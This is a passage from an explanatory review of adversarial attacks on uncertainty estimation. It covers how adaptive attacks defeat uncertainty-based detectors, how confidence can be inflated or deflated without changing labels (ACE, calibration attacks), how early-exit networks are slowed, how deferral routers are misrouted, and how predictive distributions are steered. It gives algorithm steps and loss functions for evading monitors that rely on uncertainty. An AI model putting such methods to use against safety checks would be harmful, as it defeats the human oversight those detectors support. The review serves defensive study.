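When Carlini and Wagner's attack did not account for the dropout detector, the detector caught 75% of the altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack added the dropout variance to its objective, but the detector still caught 60%. The optimisation worked badly because the variance is computed from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during an attack.

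In their second attempt, Carlini and Wagner drew a number of random dropout patterns and looked for an image that the network put in the same wrong class under all of them. This attack didn't target the variance directly, but the variance is close to zero when the predictions agree. It succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after their first attempt, the detector would have looked much stronger than it was.

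The dropout detector made attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large, though they were still invisible. On MNIST, they were close to noticeable. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. Hiding the parameters added little protection, since 90% of the MNIST examples made on a substitute network also worked on the original.

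Their other results are evidence against the manifold argument itself. On CIFAR-10, the density estimate was higher for the attacked image than for the original in 80% of cases. Another detector worked on MNIST only because typical attacks brighten border pixels that are nearly always black in real digits, and an attacker can leave those pixels unchanged.

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest perturbation that made a Gaussian process classifier produce a wrong label with more than 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than on the original input. The attack succeeded every time on five two-class tasks, although the confidence often ended up just below the target, at about 94.8%. For telling 3s from 8s, the average perturbation was only slightly larger than when the attack ignored uncertainty (0.030 compared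 with 0.029).

Many of these inputs also made a Bayesian neural network give wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty. The tasks were small, with 750 training examples for the Gaussian process. Attacks on one pair of clothing classes required large perturbations. Gaussian process classification requires approximations, so the experiment did not test an exact posterior.

### Attacking Bayes

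*Attacking Bayes*, the 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues, is the most thorough test of these claims. They first examined the code behind earlier positive results and found several errors:

- **A second softmax.** Standard attack software expects logits and applies the softmax function itself, but Bayesian networks usually output probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, which flattens the loss and weakens the attack.
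- **Gradients rounded to zero.** Carbone and colleagues' networks produced such large logits that many gradients became exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.
- **The wrong average.** The same code averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of attacking their averaged prediction.
- **Damaged comparison images.** Smith and Gal's code cut pixel values off at 1 in the noisy images, although the scale ran to 255. These images became nearly identical and had very low epistemic uncertainty, which made the attacked images look easy to detect. The code also left batch normalisation in training mode, so predictions could depend on which group of images the network was processing.

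After the corrections, the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST was 12% under FGSM and 2% under PGD. Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.1, which may account for part of the drop. Smith and Gal's detector did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues dispute Carbone and colleagues' experiments but not their theorem.

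They then ran their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They compared HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and *function-space variational inference*, which applies the variational objective to the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacker had full access to the model. The three tasks were classifying attacked images, detecting them, and detecting images from a different data set.

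In each detection task, half the test images were normal. The system rejected the most uncertain images at rates from 0% to 99%, and the researchers averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across these rates. If every normal image is classified correctly and every other image counts as an error, random rejection scores 50%. Feng and colleagues give the worst and best possible scores as 12.5% and 87.5%, treating the accuracy curve as a straight line. The exact limits are about 15% and 85%, because each rejection also reduces the number of images over which accuracy is computed.

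The table shows their MNIST results for a small convolutional network. PGD attacks accuracy alone. PGD+ runs 40 steps against accuracy and then 40 steps to lower uncertainty, within the same budget. In the last two columns, the other data set is Fashion-MNIST, and the attack lowers the network's uncertainty on the clothing images.

| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under PGD | Detection score, PGD | Detection score, PGD+ | Other data set, no attack | Other data set, attacked |
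|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 63% | 60% | 84% | 47% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 25% | 27% | 84% | 20% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 35% | 20% | 84% | 18% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 39% | 18% | 84% | 15% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – | – | – | – |

The Bayesian networks were no more accurate under PGD than the ordinary one. HMC would have taken too much computation on CIFAR-10, where the other three methods and an ordinary network all had accuracies of 4–5% under PGD.

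Most methods failed to detect the attack even when it targeted only accuracy. As in the two-class example, the attacked images had lower entropy than normal ones, so the system rejected the normal ones first. Rejecting images with unusually low entropy instead would not work for long, because an attacker could aim for a typical level of uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods fail, but HMC is a partial exception. On MNIST, the HMC network detected attacks better than chance, even under PGD+. On Fashion-MNIST, its score fell to 48% under PGD and 41% under PGD+. A better approximation to the posterior may therefore help a little. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks would be more robust.

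The last column shows how an attacker can make a network reject normal inputs without altering them. The attack changed only the clothing images, lowering their uncertainty below that of the digits, so the digits became the most uncertain images in the test. A hospital that sent the most uncertain half of its scans to a radiologist could end up sending ordinary scans and letting the model diagnose the unfamiliar ones. With a fixed uncertainty threshold, the system would treat the ordinary scans as before, but it would also accept the unfamiliar ones.

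FGSM did far less damage than PGD. On CIFAR-10, the scores for detecting inputs from another data set were 78–81% without an attack and 73–78% under FGSM, but only 15% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the detectors look robust.

### Conflicting results since 2025

Some newer work still reports that uncertainty rises under attack. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell landmines from grenades, projectiles and rockets in simulated images. For one image, every attack changed the predicted label, and the variance across 100 dropout passes rose from 0.22 to 0.56 under the strongest FGSM attack and to 5.6 under the strongest PGD attack.

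This is weak evidence that variance can be used to detect attacks. The figures come from a single image, and the paper gives no detection rate. One noisy image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.84, so a threshold low enough to catch the FGSM attacks would also have flagged it.

How the researchers measured uncertainty may explain why PGD had the opposite effect from the one Feng and colleagues found. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so a value of 5.6 suggests that they used logits. This network applies dropout just before the last layer, so doubling the features that feed into the logits quadruples the logits' variance. PGD could therefore raise this variance while making the predicted probabilities more certain. Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that uncertainty may not rise under every attack.

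Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, report that attacks often lowered, rather than raised, the uncertainty of CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. This happened on CIFAR-10, even though no pixel value changed by more than 1/255, and on several other data sets. The researchers used two strong standard attacks designed to change the predicted label. They also propose a way of retraining CLIP to correct the problem.

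### What an attack that ignores the detector can show

If an attack lowers uncertainty without being designed to, as with CLIP, then a detector that flags high uncertainty fails even before attackers adapt to it. An adaptive attacker can use the same attack or a better one.

Catching such attacks is a much easier test. A detector that passes it may still be useful against people who run standard software without adapting it, and against accidental damage such as sensor noise. But passing is little evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who knows how it works. The dropout detector caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but almost none once the attacks were adapted to it. To support a stronger claim, the landmine researchers would have to attack the label and the variance together, and report how many attacks they caught on a large set of images.

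Evaluations of a detector would also need to report false alarms. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving the share of attacks that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. Even a detector that catches 95% of attacks at that setting may not be good enough if attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches.

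## How can an attacker change a model's confidence and leave its answers alone?

In most attacks in the previous section, the attacker wanted to change the model's answer and lowered its uncertainty only to avoid detection. An attacker can also keep the answer and change only the uncertainty. An *under-confidence attack* raises the stated uncertainty, so that a system abstains, slows down or sends its human reviewers more cases than they can handle. An *over-confidence attack* lowers the stated uncertainty, so that doubtful cases pass unchecked.

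*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an attack that raises a model's uncertainty and one that lowers it. A doctor may use a model's uncertainty to decide which tumour outlines need a closer look, and an attack that makes every outline seem doubtful wastes the doctor's time. A system that counts people in a crowd from video may undercount in bad light. If an attack has lowered the system's stated uncertainty, the police may trust the count and fail to act when the crowd becomes dangerous.

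### Why monitoring accuracy misses these attacks

If no label changes, accuracy can't change either, however badly the attack has distorted the confidence scores.

These attacks do change other figures, such as the number of cases the model defers. Suppose a hospital's model reads 1,000 scans a day and normally defers 50 of them. An attack that pushes another 200 over the uncertainty threshold makes the queue of deferred scans five times as long, and someone will notice. An over-confidence attack is harder to spot, because it shortens the queue and the extra errors are discovered only once the true diagnoses are known. An attacker can also combine the two, making one easy scan look doubtful for every doubtful scan that slips through, so that the queue stays the same length.

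Changing the confidence also takes a smaller perturbation than changing the label. Suppose a model with two classes is 95% confident, so the logit of its chosen class is 2.94 higher than that of the other class. To change the label, an attacker has to remove this whole gap. To push the confidence below a 90% threshold, the attacker only has to reduce the gap by 0.75. For small perturbations, the gap changes roughly in proportion to the perturbation size ε, so lowering the confidence this far takes about a quarter of the ε needed to change the label.

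### The ACE attack

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced ACE, short for "Attack on Confidence Estimation". It pushes correct predictions towards the decision boundary and wrong ones away from it:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its own answer with respect to the input, and keep only the sign for each pixel value, as in FGSM.
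2. If the answer is right, subtract ε times these signs from the input, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, add them, which raises the confidence.
3. Check the label of the altered input. If it is the same as before, stop.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and repeat step 2 from the original input. After 15 failed attempts, leave the input as it was.

The black-box version computes the gradient on a substitute and needs only the labels from the real model.

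Suppose a model labels each of three X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture", and a step of size ε changes the gap between the model's two logits by 2.

| X-ray | Answer | Confidence before | Gap before | Change in gap | Gap after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 95% | 2.94 | −2 | 0.94 | 72% |
| B | right | 80% | 1.39 | −1 | 0.39 | 60% |
| C | wrong | 65% | 0.62 | +2 | 2.62 | 93% |

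For X-ray B, the full step would have made the gap negative and changed the label, so the attack halved the step. Before the attack, a system that answers only when its confidence is at least 75% would answer A and B correctly and defer C. After the attack, it would defer A and B and answer C incorrectly. Accuracy stays at 67%, but the AURC rises from 0.11 to 0.61, the best and worst values possible with one error in three.

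ACE can do some damage without succeeding on every input, because it only has to give one wrong answer a higher confidence than one right answer. A label attack achieves nothing unless it moves an input across the decision boundary.

### ACE on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They scale pixel values to the range 0 to 1 and multiply the AURC by 1,000, and the figures below use the same scales.

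EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, started with an AURC of 69.1. A black-box attack with ε = 0.05 raised it to 300.9, while accuracy stayed at 77.67%. A model with this accuracy would have an AURC of about 223 if it abstained at random, so using the attacked confidence scores to decide when to abstain was worse than choosing at random.

The white-box attack did more damage with a tenth of that budget. With ε = 0.005, the AURC was 553.3, close to the worst possible value of about 558. Galil and El-Yaniv note that if a user had asked for only the most confident 20% of answers, almost all of them would have been wrong.

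The next table compares single networks with ensembles of ResNet-50 networks under the white-box attack.

| Model | AURC, no attack | AURC, ε = 0.0005 | AURC, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 69.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 |

The attack hurts ensembles less, and larger ones least, but nearly all of this advantage disappears at the larger budget. The smaller budget is hard to use in practice because ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so an attacker who has to submit such a file cannot make a change of 0.0005. Ensembles kept more of their advantage in the black-box tests. With ε = 0.005, the AURC rose to 437 for a single ResNet-50 and to 279 for an ensemble of five, even though the attacker's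 substitute consisted of ResNet-50 networks in both cases.

*SelectiveNet* is a network with a separate output trained to decide whether to answer. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 version answered 77.8% of the images with an error rate of 0.67%. ACE with ε = 0.005 raised that error rate to 8.29% with the same share of images answered. Wrong answers then made up 6.45% of all images (8.29% of 77.8%), while the network misclassifies 6.46% of all images. It therefore answered nearly every image it misclassified and abstained almost only on images it had classified correctly.

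The attack on SelectiveNet worked slightly better when it targeted the ordinary softmax confidence than when it targeted the output that decides whether to answer (8.29% compared with 7.72%). For Monte Carlo dropout at larger budgets, attacking a single pass without dropout also did more harm than attacking the predictive entropy over many passes. An engineer who tests only the direct attack on an uncertainty score may therefore overestimate the score's robustness.

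ACE is a fairly crude attack because it computes the gradient only once. For some models and shares of inputs answered, ε = 0.05 did less damage than ε = 0.005, probably because the larger step overshot. Galil and El-Yaniv expect an iterative version to be stronger. They found that standard adversarial training gave little protection.

### Attacks that need no labels

The main weakness of ACE is that the attacker has to know in step 2 whether the model's answer is right, and someone attacking thousands of images may not have the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's answers instead. They also describe an attack on a lender that works without knowing which applicants would default. The lender approves loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. The attacker raises the model's confidence in every "approve" and lowers it in every "reject",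 so the lender makes more bad loans.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues drop the question of correctness altogether. They write both attacks as one problem:

minimise γ · U(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here U is the model's uncertainty, and γ is 1 for an over-confidence attack and −1 for an under-confidence attack. They tested only over-confidence attacks. For methods that average several predictions, such as dropout and ensembles, they compare three losses:

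- The *minimum variance attack* minimises the variance of the predictions.
- The *auto-target attack*, which they adapt from Carlini and Wagner, raises the average probability of the likeliest wrong class.
- The *stabilising attack* raises the average probability of whichever class is already the most probable.

The minimum variance attack reaches its goal once the networks agree, even if they all give 50/50. The stabilising attack would keep pushing their predictions towards 100/0, which also removes the entropy. The auto-target attack must first cross the decision boundary, where uncertainty peaks.

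On CIFAR-10, with dropout networks and budgets (ε) from 1/255 to 8/255, the stabilising attack reduced both variance and entropy more than the other two attacks did. Neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy. Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, which were unfamiliar to the networks, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. As ε grew, the networks began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

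Ledda and colleagues found deep ensembles the least robust method and dropout the most robust. At 8/255, their attacks reduced the variance to about 0.000001 for an ensemble of five and about 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. The ACE results seem to contradict this because Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, not with dropout. In the black-box ACE tests at ε = 0.05, the AURC roughly tripled for two dropout models and rose 4.6- to 6-fold for the ensemble. This evidence is weak because the models had different architectures. Still, both papers are consistent with ensembles being more robust than single networks and less robust than dropout. Some of dropout's advantage may come from its random gradients, which make an attack harder to optimise but not impossible.

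Ledda and colleagues also attacked *semantic segmentation*, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly, and the minimum variance attack did not remove it. They therefore designed a loss that pushes every pixel towards the most common label in the image, usually "background". This removed both kinds of uncertainty almost everywhere, but it also changed the model's answers by erasing the objects from the output. They show the results as maps for two example images and give no overall figures.

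### Calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested attacks in both directions, again without changing any of the model's answers. Their under-confidence attack minimises the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities, and their over-confidence attack minimises 1 minus the highest. Two more attacks combine these. The *maximum miscalibration attack* raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones, as ACE does, and is the only one of the four that needs true labels. The *random confidence attack* picks a random target for each input and pushes the confidence towards it.

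In the black-box version, the attacker proposes a change to the image, queries the model, and keeps the change if it moves the confidence in the direction the attacker wants without changing the label. Unlike black-box ACE, this attack requires the model to return its confidence scores. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Average queries per image |
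|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | – |
| Under-confidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 74 |
| Over-confidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 69 |

The theoretical maximum for the calibration error is 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. The wrong answers, a share of 1 − q, can each have a confidence of 100%, which gives a gap of 1 between confidence and accuracy. The right answers, a share of q, can have a confidence barely above 1/K, which gives a gap of 1 − 1/K. Weighted by their shares, these gaps add up to 1 − q/K, or 0.99 for this network. The attacks produced a much smaller error, which Obadinma and colleagues attribute to the limited number of iterations.

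The expected calibration error in the table understates the harm of the over-confidence attack. A model that is right 88% of the time and reports 100% confidence on every input has a calibration error of only 0.12. But under the attack, a system that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 95% would answer almost everything, including most of what it gets wrong. The attack can even improve the measured calibration. A *vision transformer*, a newer kind of image network, had an accuracy of 93.5% and an average confidence of 88.2%. The attack raised its average confidence to 97.4%, and the calibration error fell from 0.064 to 0.043.

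Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues tried to move the ResNet's confidence by 10 percentage points in each direction. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For the vision transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. This may be because raising confidence requires a larger change in the logits. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% means reducing the gap between the logits by 0.81, but going from 90% to 99% means increasing it by 2.40.

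These attacks seem to work differently on graph networks. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts them to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the attacker adds or removes links instead of changing pixels. The over-confidence attack raised confidence to nearly 100%, but the under-confidence attack often failed, mainly on predictions with around 55% confidence. The paper attributes this partly to the earlier loss function and partly to how sensitive the predictions are to single links. An attacker can make a pixel change as small as needed but can only add a whole link, which may be enough to change the predicted class when confidence is 55%.

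These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors that look for unusual patterns in an image or in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-100, the detector that did best against ordinary black-box attacks had an AUC of 100% on those attacks, but 70.5% on the under-confidence version and 52.3% on the over-confidence version, where guessing would score 50%. A detector based on distances between features did better on these two versions, at 90.2% and 78.1%. On German traffic signs, two of the three detectors still had AUCs of about 93% or more against white-box calibration attacks.

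The attacks partly carry over between models. Obadinma and colleagues optimised an under-confidence attack against the vision transformer and applied it to an ensemble of the transformer and a ResNet. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92% to 71%, whereas a direct attack on the transformer alone lowered its confidence to 40%.

### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

An attacker who wants a model to accept an out-of-distribution input has to lower the model's uncertainty. The predicted label hardly matters, because none of the model's labels is correct. For example, a car's camera might record a fallen tree when the car's software can only classify objects as pedestrians, cyclists or road signs.

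Arce and colleagues ran this attack on a network trained with variational inference, using images from notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 almost removed the difference in predictive entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images. Making familiar images look unfamiliar was easier still, which fits the finding that confidence is easier to lower than to raise.

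*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) had already tested both directions on networks that output a Dirichlet distribution. The attacks target the distribution's *differential entropy*, which is low when the distribution is concentrated around one set of class probabilities. The networks tested were evidential, prior and posterior networks, and a network trained to reproduce an ensemble's predictions. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers. The table shows how well uncertainty separated the two, where 100 is a perfect score. The perturbation length was 0.5.

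| Network | No attack | Attack on familiar images | Attack on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 81.8 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| Prior | 54.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 82.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| Evidential | 80.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

With larger perturbations, several scores levelled off at exactly 15.4. That is probably the lowest possible score, reached when every familiar image is ranked as more uncertain than every unfamiliar one. Training on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 did not protect the prior network.

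On a set of tabular data, an attack on unfamiliar inputs lowered the posterior network's score from 74.5 to 32.1 when the attack's maximum length was 0.5, but the score rose to 99.4 when the maximum was 4. The attack more likely overshot at the larger limit than met a robust network, because an attacker who may use a length of 4 may also use one of 0.5, so an attack that worked properly would do at least as well with the larger limit. Kopetzki and colleagues instead suggest that the high score comes from the network's estimate of how common an input is.

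### Slowing down early-exit networks

Some systems use confidence to decide how much computation to run on each input. An *early-exit network* has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers, which saves time on easy images. An under-confidence attack can remove this saving by lowering the classifiers' confidence so that the network runs the remaining layers.

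Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) call their version DeepSloth in *A Panda?*. It uses PGD to push the output of every intermediate classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that none is confident enough for the network to stop early. They measure the computation saved by early exits with the network's *efficacy*, which is close to 1 if nearly all inputs leave at the first exits and 0 if none leaves early. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, DeepSloth reduced the efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01.

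Ordinary attacks that aim to change the label do not slow the network down. A version of PGD that attacks all the exits together raised the network's efficacy to 0.85, because the network became confident in wrong answers and stopped sooner.

The standard DeepSloth attack also reduced accuracy from 88% to 13%, which any monitor would detect. Hong and colleagues therefore tried a variant that slightly favours the true label at every exit. It kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02. However, the attacker needs the true labels to use this variant, and the seven-point drop in accuracy might still attract attention.

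Computing a perturbation takes more work than the attack makes the victim do, so attacking a single powerful computer is inefficient. The attack is more worthwhile when a small device runs the first layers and sends only difficult images to a server. In one such setup, the device normally sent 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, with an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds, while the attacker needed about 2 milliseconds per image. An attacker can also compute one perturbation and add it to every image, but this reduced the VGG-16 network's efficacy only to 0.62.

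Researchers have since extended such attacks to language models. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) lists one from 2023 that stops early-exit language models from using their exits. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that slows robots controlled by vision-language models by up to 6.96 times. It provokes needlessly long reasoning instead of lowering confidence at an exit.

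### Misrouting cases in learning to defer

A threshold on uncertainty can only decide between answering and deferring. In *learning to defer*, engineers train a separate router that sends each case to the model or to one of several experts, whichever is likely to do best. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on this router alone. The untargeted attack sends a case to any choice except the best one. The targeted attack sends it to an expert the attacker chooses, perhaps a specialist who charges per case and shares the fee with the attacker.

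They tested both on CIFAR-100 with a model and three simulated experts, each of whom was right 94% of the time on certain classes. One expert knew only a few classes, and the attacker knew this. The whole system's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2% under the untargeted attack, and to 13.4% when the attacker sent cases to the weak expert. It fell less when the attacker sent cases to one of the other two experts, to 54.4% for one and 45.4% for the other.

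Neither attack is designed to make the model or the experts worse at their own tasks, so a hospital that checked its model and each radiologist separately, on cases suited to them, could find nothing wrong. It would have to measure the accuracy of the whole system, including the routing, to notice the attack. Montreuil and colleagues trained a router to resist such perturbations. With this router, the system's accuracy was 49.8% under the untargeted attack and 64.8% when the attacker targeted the weak expert, but accuracy on normal images fell to 67.0%.

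## How can an attacker steer a whole predictive distribution?

The attacks in the previous section raise or lower a model's uncertainty. When a model predicts a quantity, such as a stopping distance or tomorrow's electricity demand, its output is a distribution over a continuous range, and an attacker can also try to give that distribution a particular mean, spread or tail. Arce and colleagues designed general attacks of this kind on Bayesian models, and others have attacked forecasts of share prices, electricity use and the weather.

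### Attacks without a label to flip

A regression model has no decision boundary that an attack must cross. Even a tiny change to the input usually moves the prediction a little, and the attacker can choose how far to push it. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes how false electricity-meter readings can bias a local forecast and lead a virtual power plant, which pools many small energy sources, to make bad trades. An attacker who wants to profit might prefer to bias the forecast by 3% every day rather than produce one absurd forecast that somebody would investigate.

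The attacker can also change the predicted uncertainty while leaving the point prediction alone. In the earlier stopping-distance example, suppose an attack on the wet-leaves input lowers the predicted standard deviation from 10 m to 2 m, the figure for a dry road. The predicted risk of needing more than 50 m falls from 16% to about 3 in 10 million. The model still predicts 40 m, so its average error is unchanged, but a car that relies on the predicted risk will brake too late.

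### Choosing a target

Arce and colleagues set up two optimisation problems. In the *expectation attack*, the attacker picks a quantity g that depends on the outcome y, and a target value G* for its average:

minimise ( E[g(x′, y)] − G* )² over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The average is over the posterior predictive distribution for the altered input x′. If g(y) = y, the attack moves the mean. If g is 1 when the stopping distance exceeds 50 m and 0 otherwise, the attack moves the risk of a collision. If g is the utility of an action, the attack moves the expected utility, which a decision-maker compares between actions.

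In the *distribution attack*, the attacker specifies a complete target distribution π_A and looks for the input whose prediction comes closest to it:

minimise KL( π_A(y) ‖ p(y | x′, D) ) over the same x′

The target distribution might have the same mean as the original prediction but four times the variance. If the allowed perturbation is too small to reach the target, the attack produces the closest distribution it can, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This may move the mean off target to bring the variance closer, or the reverse.

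### Estimating the gradients

Both attacks follow a gradient, as PGD does. The attacker can compute this gradient exactly for simple models, but has to estimate it from samples for most Bayesian models, and the obvious estimates are biased.

For the expectation attack, the gradient is a product:

2 · (current expectation − G*) · (rate at which the expectation changes with the input)

Both factors are averages over samples, and using the same samples for both makes their errors correlated. Suppose the expectation is already on target and the true rate of change is zero, but sampling noise makes the estimates both +1 half the time and both −1 the other half. Each estimate is right on average, yet their product is always +1, so the attack keeps moving when it should stay still. With independent samples, the product is +1 and −1 equally often and averages zero. Arce and colleagues therefore draw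 two separate sets of samples at each step.

Separate samples are not enough to give the distribution attack an unbiased gradient estimate, because the gradient contains a ratio. The numerator is the rate at which the predicted density of an outcome changes with the input, and the denominator is the density itself. Both are averages over parameter settings. Suppose the true density is 0.2, and a small sample gives an estimate of 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. The reciprocal of the true density is 5, but the average of 1/0.1 and 1/0.3 is about 6.7. A larger sample reduces this bias but does not remove it.

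*Multi-level Monte Carlo* removes the bias by writing the exact answer as an infinite sum. The first term is the ratio computed from a small batch of samples. Each later term is a correction, equal to the ratio from a batch twice as large as the last minus the average of the ratios from that larger batch's two halves. The attack computes only a few randomly chosen terms and divides each by the probability of choosing it, which makes the estimate right on average. Large batches are chosen so rarely that the expected computation stays finite.

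### How far the mean can move

Bayesian linear regression, with its exact predictive distribution, shows what limits these attacks. The predictive mean is xᵀμ, where μ is the posterior mean of the coefficients. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes it the most when it points in the direction of μ, so

largest possible shift = ε · ‖μ‖

Arce and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two inputs and true coefficients of −1 and 2. The coefficient vector has length √5, about 2.24, so a perturbation of length 0.2 can move the mean by at most about 0.45.

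This conflicts with a result in the same paper, which reports that a perturbation of about 0.2 moved the mean from −0.5 to 1.9. By the formula, that shift of 2.4 needs an ε of about 1.07. The paper also reports that the attack reached its target of 3 at an ε of about 0.3. Both shifts are around five times what the formula allows. The plot probably uses a different scale for ε, and it is safer to rely on the formula.

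If the attacker may change each input by up to ε, the limit is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so it grows with the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and coefficients of ±0.1, changing every input by 0.01 can shift the mean by 1.

### Why the variance is harder to move

As in the earlier regression example, the predictive variance is xᵀSx + σ², where S is the posterior covariance of the coefficients and σ² is the noise variance. The attacker can change only the epistemic term, xᵀSx, so no input can bring the predictive variance below σ². With plenty of training data, σ² makes up almost all of the variance.

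The next table shows how much an attacker can still change the predictive distribution. It assumes a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 for each coefficient and uncorrelated training inputs with a mean square of 1. The attack starts from (0.43, 0.33), a point that Arce and colleagues used, and has a budget of ε = 2. It keeps the mean fixed by moving the input at right angles to the coefficients.

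| Training points | Variance before | Highest variance under attack | Target (four times the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.58 | 4.11 |
| 700 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 4.00 |

With ten points, the attacker would need an ε of about 5.3 to reach the target, putting the input nearly six standard deviations from the centre of the training data. A simple outlier check would catch that. Arce and colleagues likewise found that their attack on a model with little data moved inputs away from the training points and still fell short of its target.

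An attacker is just as constrained when lowering the variance. At the starting point above, the variance can fall by at most 0.03. With ten training points, an input at distance 10 from the centre has a variance of 10.1. The same budget can lower this to 6.8, but only by moving the input closer to the data. This link between lower variance and real familiarity is not guaranteed in a neural network, because a small change to the input can greatly change its features.

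*Collinearity*, meaning a strong correlation between inputs, can leave epistemic uncertainty even when the data set is large. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain few cases in which one is high and the other low, so the model learns little about such cases. Arce and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with a correlation of about 0.98 and found that an attack with ε = 2 could raise the variance, though it also shifted the mean. The effect should be small, because the formula allows a rise of only about 5% for the correlated inputs they describe, when the target was a fourfold increase. An attacker who can alter the training data can instead change S itself, as in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025).

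The noise floor exists only if the noise is assumed to be the same for every input. Many networks, including the members of a deep ensemble, instead predict the noise variance from the input. An attacker can then change the stated aleatoric uncertainty too, although the real randomness of the outcome stays the same. The attack on the wet-leaves input could work this way. An attacker can also raise a classifier's stated uncertainty by moving an input close to a decision boundary, where even a single network gives high entropy.

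### Results on real data

Arce and colleagues attacked linear models of wine quality, buildings' heating needs and Californian house prices. In the expectation attack, they aimed for twice the average outcome in the training data. In the distribution attack, they aimed for twice the predicted mean and four times the variance. The table shows the remaining distance to each target.

| Data set | Error to target mean, no attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | KL divergence from target, no attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
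|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Heating | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The expectation attack works, and the housing model is the easiest to steer. At ε = 0.2, the attack raised that model's error against the true house prices from 0.80 to 2.31.

Arce and colleagues also read the falling KL divergences as evidence that the attack manipulates uncertainty. The housing figures suggest otherwise. For two normal distributions, where the target has mean m_A and variance s_A² and the prediction has mean m and variance s², the divergence is

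½ · ln(s² / s_A²) + (s_A² + (m_A − m)²) / (2s²) − ½

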